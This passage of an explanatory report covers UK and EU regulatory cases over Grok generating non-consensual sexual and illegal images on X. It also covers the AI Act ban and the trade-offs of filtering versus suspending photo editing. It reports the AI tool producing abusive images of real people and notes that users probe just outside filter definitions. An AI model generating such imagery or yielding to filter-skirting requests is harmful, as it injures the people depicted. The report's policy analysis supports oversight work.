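| Is the image gone? | How quickly did the company remove illegal images once it knew of them? |
| Did anyone report the fault? | Could users report illegal content easily, and did the company act on their reports? |

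An illegal image does not by itself prove a breach, because the Act requires proportionate measures, not perfect ones. A company that fails to carry out a legally required risk assessment of a new feature is in breach even if its filters work. gpt-oss-safeguard judges single items, so its verdicts would not show whether a company's measures were proportionate or whether it had assessed the risk.

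Ofcom kept its investigation open after X restricted the Grok account because it still had to examine what X had done before and during the episode. A developer can reasonably close an incident once the repair passes its tests, but the incident records then become evidence. Ofcom can require a company to supply accurate and complete information and fine it for failing to do so. An operator should therefore keep the risk assessment as it stood on launch day, along with the time of each report, decision and removal.

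The law also draws distinctions that don't match technical ones. The Online Safety Act treats an AI-generated image that a user shares on X like any other post. But a chatbot can fall outside the Act if people use it only to talk to the chatbot, it doesn't search several websites or databases, and it can't generate pornography. Ofcom says that gaps in how the Act covers chatbots prevented it from investigating the creation of illegal images inside standalone Grok. The same prompt could therefore produce the same image in standalone Grok and on X, but only the image on X would be part of Ofcom's case.

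### The UK case in December 2026

Ofcom's official case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), still listed the investigation into the company that provides X as open at the start of December. Ofcom had not issued a provisional notice, which it uses to tell a company that it has reasonable grounds to believe there was a breach. If it issued one, X could reply before any final decision.

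In October Ofcom narrowed the case. Its staff had found that some accounts could open age-restricted pornography on X without proving their age. The flaw was not directly connected to the reports about Grok, and X fixed it when Ofcom raised it. Ofcom then set aside the duties on children's access to harmful content, without deciding whether X had breached them. The case still covers X's duty to protect people from illegal content, including how it handles complaints and reports.

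If Ofcom finds a breach, it can order changes and fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order payment companies or advertisers to withdraw from a service, or internet providers to block it.

Ofcom opened the investigation a week after first contacting X, but nearly eleven months later it had not reached a provisional view. The restrictions on standalone Grok came within weeks and, by Ofcom's account, followed its informal engagement with the company. Ofcom may not have caused them, because X was also under pressure from the press and other governments at the time. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports that the UK's data protection regulator had also opened an investigation.

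### The European case and a new ban

The European Commission opened its case on 26 January 2026 under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to look for and reduce systemic risks. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists three such risks: the spread of illegal content, effects on gender-based violence, and serious harm to physical and mental well-being. The Commission is also examining whether X sent it a special risk report on Grok's functions before deploying them, which the Act requires for functions with a critical impact on a platform's risks.

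At the same time, the Commission extended an older investigation into how X chooses which posts users see to cover X's move to a Grok-based recommendation system, according to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*. That system could help spread the images Grok generates.

X has published three annual risk reports, and Vergnolle found that none mentions Grok. She argues that this omission was wrong because Grok is either part of X's own service or a system related to it. In one of the reports, X rates the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" and considers its controls adequate. The sections on protecting minors mostly cover checking users' ages and limiting minors' access. These measures could not have prevented this harm, since a child in a photograph need not have an account on X.

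Vergnolle is a critic of X, and the Commission has not yet ruled on her reading of the law. If it accepts that reading, platforms will find it harder to leave a chatbot out of their assessments on the grounds that a sister company runs it. The rule would also be useful to engineers, because the risk came from combining an image tool with a social network, and assessing either one alone could miss it.

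The case was still undecided in early December 2026. The Commission has fined X €120 million under the same Act, but not over Grok. It has so far fined only three companies, although it has made preliminary findings of a breach in 20 cases, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. Critics call the Commission hesitant. It replies that its decisions have to withstand legal challenges, and that it wants better services more than penalties.

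Since 2 December another law, the AI Act, has barred companies from selling or operating in the EU any AI system that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, up to 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). National authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce the ban. It applies to the AI system itself, so it can cover an image tool that isn't connected to a social network.

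It is less clear how much a general-purpose image tool must do to comply, and the Commission is taking comments on its draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. Vergnolle doubts that new prohibitions are more useful than vigorously enforcing the existing ones. But a regulator can't enforce a duty that the law doesn't impose, so the UK's difficulty with standalone Grok is a reason to want both new prohibitions and vigorous enforcement.

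### Restricting the feature or suspending it

xAI has used both approaches. In July 2025 it stopped the Grok account's public replies but left private chat running, which removed the route by which the posts reached other people. The restrictions on pictures in January 2026 were narrower. They left the image tool available and tried to block one kind of result.

The argument for a narrow restriction is that most uses of a photo editor, such as restoring old family pictures or changing a background, are harmless and would be lost if the operator switched off editing altogether. However, a narrow restriction requires the system to recognise what it should block. A rule about bikinis also needs a definition of revealing clothing, and users will look for images that fall just outside it.

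Suspending an image-editing feature stops abuse without requiring anyone to identify which requests are abusive. The amount of legitimate use it blocks, relative to the abuse it prevents, depends on whether a working filter exists. For example, people might request a million edits a day, 5,000 of them abusive, and a filter might catch 90% of the abusive requests while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest.

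| | Abusive images made per day | Harmless edits blocked per day |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 5,000 | 0 |
| Filter | 500 | 9,950 |
| Suspension | 0 | 995,000 |

Before the filter is ready, suspending the feature blocks about 200 harmless edits for each abusive image it prevents. Once the filter works, suspension blocks nearly 2,000 harmless edits for each additional abusive image it prevents. The case for suspension is therefore strongest on the first day, when the operator knows that people are abusing the feature and has nothing better in place. Suspension also usually only delays harmless edits, while a victim can't take back an abusive image once it has been published.

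According to Ars Technica, Musk accused Grok's critics of looking for an "excuse for censorship". The objection has some force against blocking the whole chatbot in a country, as Indonesia and Malaysia did, because that also removes lawful conversations unrelated to images. It is weak against a pause on altering photographs of real people, because users can still write what they like and make pictures of anything else. The tool would have to recognise that a photograph contains a person, but that is much easier than judging whether the result would be sexual or whether the person consented.

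Suspending the feature does not remove existing images, so the operator still has to find and delete them. The suspension also has to cover every route to the same model. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* notes that putting Grok inside X gave its image tool a much larger audience. That makes X the obvious place to suspend the tool first, but people can still make an image in the standalone app and post it on X.

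The operator should decide in advance what would justify bringing the feature back. In the example, a limit of about one abusive image a day means a failure rate of 0.02%. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 15,000 varied abusive requests, none of which produces an abusive image. An operator that can't meet such a standard could still restore the editor for landscapes and objects but exclude photographs of people.
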